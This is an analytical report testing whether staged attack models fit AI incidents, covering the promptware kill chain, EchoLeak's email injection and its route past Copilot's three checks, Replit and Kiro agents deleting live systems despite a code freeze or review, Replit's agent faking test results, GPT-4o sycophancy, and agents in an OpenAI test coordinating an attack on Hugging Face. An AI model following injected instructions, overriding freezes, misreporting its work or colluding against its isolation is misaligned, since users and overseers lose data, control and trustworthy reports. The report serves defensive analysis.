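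Anthropic had different chances to detect the campaign than the targets did. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and each small job looked harmless to Claude on its own. This deception happened before reconnaissance, where no target could see it, and the 2011 chain has no stage for it. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. An analyst who draws one chain for this case has to choose whether to draw it from the targets' position or Anthropic's.

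The campaign also weakens the argument that attackers reveal themselves by reusing tools. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use, so finding one on a network doesn't show who put it there. Anthropic could connect the break-ins because it saw the same accounts being used against many targets. Its report contains no network addresses or file fingerprints that a target could search for.

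If "a handful" means five, the group got into one target in six. Seven independent stages would produce that result if the attacker passed each one about 77% of the time. The real success rate may have been higher, since Anthropic could see only what went through Claude. Little outside evidence is available to check any of this. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for the campaign closely follows Anthropic's account and describes the link to China only as likely.

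### The promptware kill chain

The spies used an AI system to attack ordinary networks. When the AI system is the target, several of the 2011 stages don't clearly apply, because the attacker may not need a malicious file or a software flaw. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt proposed a replacement in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They use "promptware" to mean any text, image or sound input meant to make an application built on a language model do something malicious with the application's own permissions. They argue that people call the whole attack "prompt injection" when the term describes only how the attacker gets in.

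| Promptware stage | What happens | Nearest part of the 2011 chain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the material that the model processes | Delivery and exploitation |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model to do things it would normally refuse | None |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data, tools and services it can reach | Reconnaissance, but after entry |
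| Persistence | The instructions stay in the application's memory or in a database it consults | Installation |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | Command and control |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or services | Part of actions on objectives |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or controls a device | Actions on objectives |

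Nassi and colleagues use "privilege" to mean how readily a language model does what it was trained to refuse, since the model has no administrator account to take over. Persistence can be weaker or stronger. Instructions in an old email take effect only if the application retrieves that email, while instructions in a chatbot's long-term memory can affect every later conversation.

The biggest change is to reconnaissance. In Lockheed Martin's kill chain, spies study a company before they send anything, which gives defenders an early stage to watch. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a Lawfare article, that promptware does its reconnaissance after it has got in, using the AI model's ability to reason about what it can reach. A defender who waits for signs of reconnaissance will be watching a system that the attacker has already entered. Human attackers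 presumably still do research beforehand, but the promptware chain leaves that work out.

One of the paper's main examples is an attack on Google's assistant that began with a calendar invitation. Researchers hid instructions in the invitation's title, where they stayed until the user asked about upcoming meetings. A later, innocent reply from the user made the assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. The attack includes initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and the final action.

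Whether that counts as a complete kill chain depends on the version of the paper. The January 2026 version had five stages and said that several studies, including this one, had already demonstrated the complete chain. The February version had seven stages. It added reconnaissance and a separate stage for command and control, which the January version had treated as an advanced form of persistence. No attack in the February data completes the chain. Another demonstration, against an application that lets Claude operate a computer, filled all five columns in January's table but became a "four-stage chain" in February. The attacks were the same in both versions, so a stage count means little without the list of stages.

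### Thirty-six attacks

For the February version, Nassi and colleagues applied their seven stages to 36 incidents and studies.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

None reached six or seven. The table shows 22 cases that reached at least four stages, whereas the paper's abstract says at least 21. The discrepancy is harmless, but the table is weaker evidence of a trend than the paper suggests. The paper reports that attacks with four or more stages rose from none in 2023 to seven in 2024 and 15 in 2025–2026. That is 58% of the 12 cases in 2024 and 71% of the 21 cases in 2025–2026, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The 2023 figure is based on three cases.

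Reconnaissance and command and control are both rare. Reconnaissance is marked in only one case, and command and control worked through prompts in only two. In the first, in October 2024, ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new instructions from the web. The second was an attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In several other cases, the attacker used a prompt injection to run code and then installed conventional malware with its own control server. The 2011 chain fits those attacks from the installation onward.

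The labels are open to dispute. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, compared its categories with those in the paper and found that several entries under privilege escalation instead describe how the attack arrived or what it targeted. If each of the 13 four-stage cases had been given one stage too many, the number of cases with at least four stages would fall from 22 to nine.

The sample supports only limited conclusions. It mixes researchers' demonstrations with real attacks, and researchers who want to impress a conference have reason to add stages that a real attacker would skip. It contains only attacks, so it cannot show whether staged models fit AI failures in general. Most of those attacks succeeded, and estimating how often defenders stop an attack at each stage would require data on failed attacks too.

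### One email, four stages

Nassi and colleagues count EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as four stages. The attacker sends one email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an email in an employee's mailbox that looks like ordinary business correspondence. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot gathers relevant material, including the email, and follows the email's instructions. Its answer contains an image whose web address includes confidential details from the employee's files or messages. When the employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker.

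The attack had to pass three automatic checks. A classifier screened incoming material for injected prompts, but the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list could fetch things from elsewhere. Researchers at Aim Security worked out how to pass all three checks and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing the service in May.

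The four stages that fit most easily are initial access, when Copilot reads the email; privilege escalation, when it follows the email's instructions; persistence, while the email waits in the mailbox; and the theft. These are functions the attack needs in order to work, not four acts by the attacker, who does nothing after sending the email, or four moments when somebody could intervene.

Days may pass before the employee asks the question, and a program could examine the mailbox again in that time. Once the employee asks, Copilot follows the email's instructions and answers, and the data is stolen, all while a page loads. No person can step in that quickly, and the employee would see at most what looks like a broken image. The email also instructs Copilot not to mention it.

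Microsoft had between one and three moments to stop the attack. The high count treats each of the three automatic checks as a separate moment. The low count treats them as one, because they were all in the same product and an attacker could rehearse against them together before sending anything. Microsoft's customers probably had none. Ravia (2025), writing for the team that found the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reported that, as far as they knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

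Rehearsal also makes the product formula less accurate, because the formula treats every stage as a new chance to fail. Before the researchers found their three workarounds, an email like this would almost always have failed. Afterwards, it would have worked on nearly any customer whose Copilot retrieved it, until Microsoft changed the product. Multiplying three middling probabilities would give the wrong success rate for both periods.

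Even so, part of the kill chain's logic holds for EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of four conditions: an email from outside, an assistant with access to the organisation's content, a model that follows instructions in what it retrieves, and a way for data to get out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. This is the "one mitigation" argument again, but applied to conditions that exist at the same time. A designer can remove one months before an attacker writes the email, so nobody has to catch the attack in progress. Identifying an attack's functions is therefore useful for designing a system, but people monitoring it need to know when events happen.

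Two attacks with similar functions can leave different evidence. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's inbox. The agent sent the data from its side of the service instead of through the user's browser, so the user's employer might have had no record of it.

An attack can also have few functions but take many attempts. The list of 36 includes Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency in a public contest. Someone talked it into handing over about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. A stage count leaves out the 481 failed attempts, which would have been the most useful part of the record for a defender trying to prevent another successful attack.

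### NVIDIA's shorter chain

The chip company NVIDIA has its own five-stage version for attacks on AI applications, set out in *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. In "recon" the attacker studies the application, and in "poison" the attacker places malicious input where the model will process it. In "hijack" the input takes control of the model's output. In "persist" the attacker's influence lasts, and "impact" is the harm. A loop called "iterate/pivot" covers attacks on agents that spread or receive new orders.

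Reconnaissance stays at the beginning here, which makes it easier to find moments to intervene. NVIDIA says attackers often probe an application to see how it responds, and recommends watching for unusual inputs and removing revealing details from error messages. Nassi and colleagues list no mitigation for their later kind of reconnaissance. Victims can't always watch for probes, though, because an attacker can subscribe to a widely sold assistant and experiment on that copy, where only the vendor could notice.

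NVIDIA describes a hypothetical attack on an application that answers questions from a database. The attacker writes a forum post with hidden instructions, the application copies the post into its database, and it later retrieves the post to answer another user's question. NVIDIA calls persistence in this example "automatic", since the post keeps working as long as it stays in the database. The attacker therefore completes a whole stage without doing anything more. The example still suggests a useful control, which is to find and delete the post. Good records of where each item came from would make that easier.

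EchoLeak would fit all five of NVIDIA's stages if the researchers' experiments count as reconnaissance and the email's wait in the mailbox counts as persistence. It fits four of the seven stages in the promptware chain. If a manager compared these results as percentages, 100% and 57%, the difference would come from the models, because both describe the same email.

NVIDIA's advice is more useful than its stage boundaries. For "hijack", it recommends processing untrusted material separately from confidential data, which would remove one of the conditions EchoLeak depended on. For "impact", it suggests requiring approval before sensitive actions and restricting where a browser can send requests. Microsoft already restricted browser requests, but EchoLeak got around this through an approved address. NVIDIA also promotes its own guardrail software in the article and reports no test of how often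 any of these controls works.

### How much of the promise survives

Nassi and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in January that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time, and offered the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further. It links the components of an injected prompt to the promptware stages in a many-to-many table, treats every stage as optional, and advises analysts to use such tables instead of forcing attacks into a sequence.

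The stronger reply from Nassi and colleagues is that the chain guides defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. A language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text, and nobody has a reliable way to make it keep them apart. The researchers conclude that defenders should assume the attacker will get in and limit what can happen next. This advice is sound, because an assistant that can't write to its own memory or send anything outside the company is less useful to an attacker, however the attack begins.

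But it differs from what Hutchins and colleagues promised in 2011, that a single control at any stage would stop the attack. Blocking persistence does nothing against an attack that finishes in one session. Blocking prompt-based command and control would have affected two of the 36 cases. The only stages every attack needs are the first and the last, and the authors advise defenders to assume the first will succeed.

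That leaves the final action as the one place where a single control could stop everything. But Nassi and colleagues reviewed the available mitigations and found that all those that prevent an attack outright, rather than making it less likely, seriously reduce what the application can do. Their example for the final stage is sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to an isolated environment. A perfect sandbox would prevent an email assistant from leaking secrets, but also from sending email.

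Staged attack models remain useful as a checklist of functions to deny an attacker when designing an AI application. They don't show that adding one control will defeat an attack, or that a seven-stage attack gives a defender seven chances to stop it. Anyone who reads a security assessment based on one of these models should ask, for each stage, who would have noticed it and how long they would have had to respond.

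### A fraud with no break-in

None of this applies to the Arup fraud, because the criminals used AI to imitate people rather than attacking an AI system. Most of the malicious users in Li and colleagues' sample also used AI to imitate people.

According to Dezeen, the fraud began with a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee in Hong Kong was suspicious at first, Fortune reported, but set his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. Business Insider reported that police told a local broadcaster the criminals had made the deepfakes from public video and audio recordings, and that the money went to five local bank accounts. Police received a report of the crime on 29 January 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

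The 2011 chain fits the early steps of the crime if an analyst interprets it loosely. The criminals did research, prepared and delivered a deception, and exploited a person's mistake. But they installed nothing and controlled no machine, and patches or antivirus software would not have helped.

A better candidate is the Online Operations Kill Chain, from *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). Nimmo and Hutchins, the same Eric Hutchins who co-wrote the 2011 paper, designed it for operations in which people target other people, including scams. The model has ten phases, and an operation can skip some of them. Analysts using it should record only what they can observe or show with high confidence. In their case studies, Nimmo and Hutchins write "No evidence" where they found nothing, and an analyst would often have to write the same for the Arup case.

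| Phase | Public evidence in the Arup case |
|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Five Hong Kong bank accounts |
| Disguising assets | Deepfakes of the finance chief and other staff |
| Gathering information | Use of public recordings |
| Coordinating and planning | No evidence |
| Testing platform defences | No evidence |
| Evading detection | Unclear, though the first message called the transaction confidential |
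| Indiscriminate engagement | No evidence |
| Targeted engagement | The message and the video call |
| Compromising assets | No evidence; Arup says that none of its systems were compromised |
| Enabling longevity | No evidence |

There is clear evidence for four phases, and they describe the fraud better than the 2011 stages do. Deepfakes fit under "disguising assets", where Nimmo and Hutchins had already listed computer-generated profile pictures and the impersonation of real people. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, made a similar point, telling the World Economic Forum that people have always deceived others for gain. After the fraud, he tried making a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, but it showed him how easy it had become to make one.

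The phases are less helpful for finding where Arup could have stopped the fraud. The recordings were already public, and the accounts were visible to banks but not to Arup. The first thing anyone at the company could notice was the message, which belongs to the eighth phase. This is why Nimmo and Hutchins want organisations to share what they see. A bank that recognised the accounts from an earlier scam could have raised the alarm, but nothing in the public record shows that any bank had that information.

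The message made the employee suspicious, but the video call reassured him, so the fraud was probably more likely to succeed with the call than with the message alone. This is a deeper problem for the idea of a chain, in which each extra step is supposed to give the defender another chance. Multiplying in a separate probability of success for the call would lower the estimated chance that the fraud succeeds, when the call probably raised it.

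The model has no phase for the 15 transfers. It covers how an operation equips itself, hides, reaches people, takes over accounts and survives exposure, but it has no equivalent of the 2011 chain's "actions on objectives". Yet the payments were Arup's best chance to stop the fraud, which came to light only when the employee contacted headquarters. If Arup had required the employee to contact headquarters through a known number before the first transfer, the criminals would probably have gained nothing from the deepfakes. An analyst would have to add a payment stage to the diagram to show this.

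## Fitting accidents with ordinary users to stages

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, when its coding agent deleted his live database. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. Unlike the Arup fraud, which criminals carried out, the deletion was an accident.

### The Replit deletion

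Lemkin posted daily about the project, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) collects many of the posts. On 17 July he was delighted with Replit, although he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of a $25 monthly plan. A day later he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false test reports. He had also learned to watch for unrequested changes and overwritten code, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his explicit permission.

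Then he returned to the tool and found the data gone. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. By its account, the agent's database queries came back empty, and the agent then ran destructive commands on the live data. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*, the agent explained that it saw an empty database and assumed the change would be safe.

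That explanation deserves little weight. A language model asked to justify an action will produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason was the cause. This agent was unreliable on other points too. It wrote that nobody could restore the database and that it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days.

On 19 July, however, Lemkin reported that a rollback had worked, and SaaStr calls the recovery successful. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as reversing database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget. The loss was temporary, although Analytics India Magazine described it as irreversible.

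SaaStr's biggest complaint is about a design in which development work and live data shared one database that the agent could change. SaaStr admits it had never imagined such an arrangement. Lemkin had given his instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent's permissions stayed the same.

| Kill chain stage | Nearest event in the Replit case |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The agent queried the database, an ordinary part of its work |
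| Weaponization | The agent composed a database command, also part of its work |
| Delivery | None; Lemkin had brought the agent in himself |
| Exploitation | None; the agent used access it already had |
| Installation | None |
| Command and control | Lemkin's chat with the agent, in which he told it to change nothing |
| Actions on objectives | The agent deleted the data |

### Three signs of a bad fit

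The rows for delivery, exploitation and installation are empty because nothing happened that belongs in them, and no investigation would fill them. Empty rows aren't conclusive on their own, since the Arup table also had several. But the Arup rows are marked "no evidence" because criminals hide their preparations, and a police file might fill some of them.

**Normal, permitted work fills other stages.** This sign is easier to miss because it makes the table look fuller. An analyst can enter the agent's query under reconnaissance and its command under weaponization, but the agent had been doing both for days with Lemkin's permission. An alarm set to catch either would have gone off constantly. The entry for command and control would be Lemkin himself, the victim, because he was giving the agent its orders.

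**The first visible sign is the harm itself.** Only the last row contains something that would alarm anyone, and by then the data was gone. The agent had invented test results and made unrequested changes the day before. That was good reason to distrust it, and Lemkin could have responded by moving the live data somewhere else. But this behaviour wasn't a step towards the deletion, because the agent didn't need to fake a test to wipe a database. Lemkin had two chances to prevent or reduce the harm if we count the earlier behaviour, and otherwise only one, the rollback. The public record shows no chance between the command and the loss.

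Attacks can also show any of these signs. An employee who steals data uses access she already has, and the EchoLeak email would have given a victim no warning. But an analyst who finds all three signs together should stop filling in the table and try another method.

### The Kiro outage

A similar accident happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025, though Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

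Amazon calls this a brief interruption and attributes it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It affected one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

These explanations are compatible, because the misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible and the agent's choice explains why it happened. The accounts differ more seriously about the requirement for a second person's approval. According to The Decoder, the engineers didn't need this approval, which AWS would normally require. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes Kiro as bypassing a two-person sign-off by inheriting an engineer's elevated access. Amazon lists mandatory peer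 review among the safeguards it added afterwards. AWS had to find the gap in its review process if the agent got around an existing review, or create a review if there was none.

Whichever account is right, the incident fits few of the kill chain's stages. Nobody delivered anything, the access was legitimate, and neither account includes a warning before the service went down. The only clear entry is again in the seventh row.

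The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Several employees told the newspaper that it had happened, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Later outages are also hard to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. An outsider who classifies such a case should record both accounts.

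### Twelve failure modes

Two deletions are too few to show what usually goes wrong between people and agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the Carnegie Mellon study, covers 695 incidents. It started from 3,754 records, 1,505 from the AI Incident Database and 2,249 from AIAAIC, a public archive of controversies over AI and automation. The researchers searched for 98 agent products by name, records that the archives had tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained.

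The researchers then read the sources behind each candidate. They excluded 135 that weren't about an agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and people, such as disputes over training data. Two researchers screened 50 candidates separately and agreed with a κ of 0.85. When the same two coded 139 incidents for what had gone wrong, κ ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type of failure.

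The search missed an estimated quarter of the relevant incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that it missed about 228 in all. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so adding the missed incidents would probably change the counts but not the categories.

The study sorts failures into 12 modes, grouped under three stages of interaction. It also codes each incident for autonomy, which was low in 453 incidents, meaning the user takes part in everything the agent contributes, and high in 242, meaning the agent works alone except when someone delegates, approves or checks in. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants, which only sometimes act through tools.

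The last column below compares the study's definition of each mode with the six kill chain assumptions. None of the 12 modes needs an adversary, so the column leaves out the assumption that there is one and gives the main other assumption that each mode breaks.

| Stage of interaction | Failure mode | Incidents at low / high autonomy | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 / 25 | Boundary: people confide in the system willingly |
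| During interaction | Unclear provenance | 184 / 40 | Trace: an invented source looks like a real one |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | 19 / 19 | Time: the user sees no step before the harm |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 45 / 36 | Boundary: the agent already has the access it misuses |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | 170 / 91 | Boundary: the agent exceeds the request, often within its permissions |
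| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 / 38 | Trace: a wrong result looks like a right one |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | 6 / 54 | Time: the action finishes before anyone can react |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 / 17 | Time: harm continues while the user tries to stop it |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 / 20 | Necessity: the harm has happened before the repair fails |
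| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 / 13 | Order: small changes add up in no fixed sequence |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 / 28 | Boundary: somebody granted the access earlier |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 / 5 | Trace: each conversation looks ordinary |

The counts add up to 1,142 because one incident can show several modes.

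"Boundary violation" is a confusing name here, because the boundary is the limit of what the user thought they had delegated. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The agent went beyond his request without anyone breaking into a system.

Some of the incidents had an adversary. In one, somebody got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. The study classifies this under "no timely intervention", along with accidents, because in both the agent acted without any check on the request. This grouping helps somebody designing the approval process, but an investigator still has to ask separately whether anyone meant harm.

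The sixth assumption, that an adversary returns and reuses methods, holds only in part, because these failures recur without an adversary. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. In 2026 a different coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. Defenders can learn from these repeated failures, but they learn about permissions and product design rather than about an opponent.

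### What "every mode at both levels" means

All 12 modes appeared at both low and high autonomy, usually in different forms. For example, "no timely intervention" includes an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final, at low autonomy, and the PocketOS deletion, at high autonomy. In both cases, nobody could object until the system had acted. A correction is enough to fix a false headline, but restoring a deleted database requires a surviving copy.

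The researchers conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of failures rather than whether they occur. Their data can't establish this because they don't know how often people used agents at each level. Low autonomy could be a hundred times safer per task and still produce examples of every failure mode. Some cells are also small, with six incidents in one and five in another. The researchers acknowledge that they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases needed no new ones.

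A buyer can't rule out any of the 12 modes just because a person takes part in every step.

### Stages of a user's involvement

The study's three stages, which superficially resemble a kill chain, come from guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and co-workers published in 2019. Those guidelines had a fourth stage, "initially", which the Carnegie Mellon researchers merged into "during interaction" because questions about what an agent is and what it can do stay open while it works.

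These stages are ordered by a user's involvement, not by an attacker's progress as in the kill chain. "During interaction" covers what people can see and control while the agent works. "When wrong" covers whether they notice an error, stop it and repair the damage. "Over time" covers what builds up through long use, such as old permissions and habits of trust. A failure doesn't have to pass through one stage to reach the next. The study uses the Kiro outage as an example of "over time" because the agent carried an engineer's authority into a new task. The deletion, however, was a single decision.

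So, unlike in an attack chain, fixing one stage doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. A product team that fixed every problem in the "during interaction" stage could still leave users at risk of dependency, and you can't calculate the chance of harm by multiplying the chances of failure at the three stages. The stages work better as a list of questions about a product. For Replit, a reviewer might have asked what the agent could change, whether the user could limit that in advance, and how the user would get the data back.

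### The case for using stages anyway

Kumar and colleagues recorded 92 agent failures with no adversary. Such failures are a practical problem for an organisation whose only method is a staged one, even though defenders of staged models can rightly say that nobody designed the models for accidents.

A better reason to try the kill chain on a suspected accident is that it helps rule out an attack. When Lemkin found his data missing, he couldn't yet know that no outsider had stolen his password. The kill chain is a good checklist of signs to look for, such as a strange login, a malicious file or a new backdoor. If the search finds nothing, the investigator should move on rather than keep looking for an attacker, or treat the agent as one just to complete the diagram.

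A more interesting defence of staged models treats the agent as an insider. Like an employee, an agent with broad access holds real credentials and can do damage without breaking in. The Decoder's account of Kiro supports the comparison, since it describes AWS as treating its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions. Some staged models have phases for malicious insiders, so perhaps one of those would fit.

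The comparison is useful for choosing controls. A company that wouldn't let a new contractor delete a live database alone has the same reasons to stop an agent from doing it. The comparison is much weaker as an argument for stages. A malicious insider has a goal and may copy files, cover tracks or prepare an exit, which are steps investigators can trace. Kiro's task was to fix a bug, and it took the destructive step as a way to do that. It is closer to a careless employee, whose mistakes don't progress through stages.

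SaaStr accused Replit's agent of trying to conceal the deletion, as a malicious insider might. But the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, and missing documentation may explain its false statement about rollbacks. Although the invented test results are harder to excuse, nothing connects them to a plan to delete the data, so they don't count as the missing stages.

The comparison also fails when an agent uses a person's account. A two-person rule works because two people must each agree. If an agent acts under an engineer's account, the system may record the agent's decision as the engineer's, even though the engineer never saw it. Giving the agent its own account with narrower permissions would at least let reviewers see whose decision they are checking.

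Any accident can be told as a sequence afterwards, but a staged model is also supposed to help with the next case. Lemkin declared a freeze, the agent queried the database, the query came back empty, the agent ran a command, and the data disappeared. The next cases went differently. PocketOS lost its data when an agent on a routine task used an access token that somebody had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion. Kiro was fixing a bug. There is no empty query in the published account of either case. In all three cases, the agent had the power to destroy something live.

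*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces an incident through a "chain of causes" that can include such conditions and needs no attacker. The causes include how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it worked (such as excessive access to tools), and its errors in understanding or deciding. These causes may all be present at once, so there may be no moment when somebody could catch the failure in progress. Analysts can also use a fault tree to show how the same conditions combine, and STPA to examine why the freeze had no effect.

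Even this approach needs evidence that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. For the Replit case, the public has Lemkin's screenshots, the company's statements and the agent's own description of what it did.

### Controls that work without an attacker

Many of a security team's tools are useless against these accidents. Scanning email, patching a flaw or blocking a hostile server wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database. Three familiar controls still help because they limit what can happen, whatever the cause.

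Limited permissions help most. Masad responded to the deletion by announcing separate development and live databases. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a copy it can't change. Under that arrangement, the July command would have wiped only test data, whether the agent had misread a query or a criminal had hijacked it. The hard part is knowing what a permission includes, as the PocketOS token shows.

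Approval steps are less dependable. AWS told The Decoder that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but AWS still had its outage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists several ways approval can fail. An agent can skip the step or inherit the authority of the person who was meant to approve the action, the step may not cover the one operation that matters, and people who approve requests all day can stop reading them. Lemkin's freeze was also an approval step, but it existed only as text that the agent could disregard. Approval counts as a control only if the database or deployment system blocks the command until a person agrees. Replit's planned chat-only mode, which lets users discuss changes without risking any, would help with part of the problem, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

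Backups don't prevent an accident, but they can limit the damage. They fall outside the kill chain, which ends when the attacker reaches the objective, and none of the tools in the 2011 table restores anything. Yet a rollback recovered Lemkin's data. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases as well as code. A backup has to be out of the agent's reach. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database. The user also has to know that the backup exists. Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could recover because he relied on the agent to tell him whether he could.

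## Fitting emergent failures to stages

Each accident with a coding agent happened when the agent ran a command that deleted a live system, but an emergent harm may have no particular moment when things go wrong. Several changes to a model's training can combine to produce behaviour that nobody chose, and many agents working at once can together do something that nobody asked any of them to do.

### The GPT-4o update

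On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

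OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

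Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and user approval scores it 0.3 points below. If user approval carries a share f of the total weight, the honest answer's lead is:

0.2(1 − f) − 0.3f = 0.2 − 0.5f

Flattery wins once f passes 0.4. Three changes that each add 0.15 to f are safe alone and in pairs, but all three bring it to 0.45, so removing any one would fix the problem. If each adds 0.25, any two are enough to cause the problem, and removing only one doesn't fix it. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell which version is closer to the truth.

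OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model, but the trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward signal did. The safety evaluations that could block a release tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

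The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This failure has no kill chain stages. Nobody broke into a system, because OpenAI's staff were changing their own model. The ratings came from outside, but the people who gave them were expressing honest opinions, so calling the ratings poisoned data would be a stretch. The decision to launch is the closest thing to a harmful step, but every update goes through a launch, including the good ones, so that step doesn't explain why this update turned out badly.

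OpenAI had time to prevent or reduce the harm. It had at least two chances, one when the testers voiced their doubts and one when staff reviewed early usage, and it acted on the second. The difficulty was the lack of a recognisable trace. One flattering reply looks much like a friendly one, so somebody has to compare many conversations to be sure that the model has changed.

### Seven hundred agents inside Hugging Face

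The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left far clearer traces. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

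The most detailed account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt warn that the model made mistakes and may have been too charitable.

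On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to fetch software. Other agents found the request and replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

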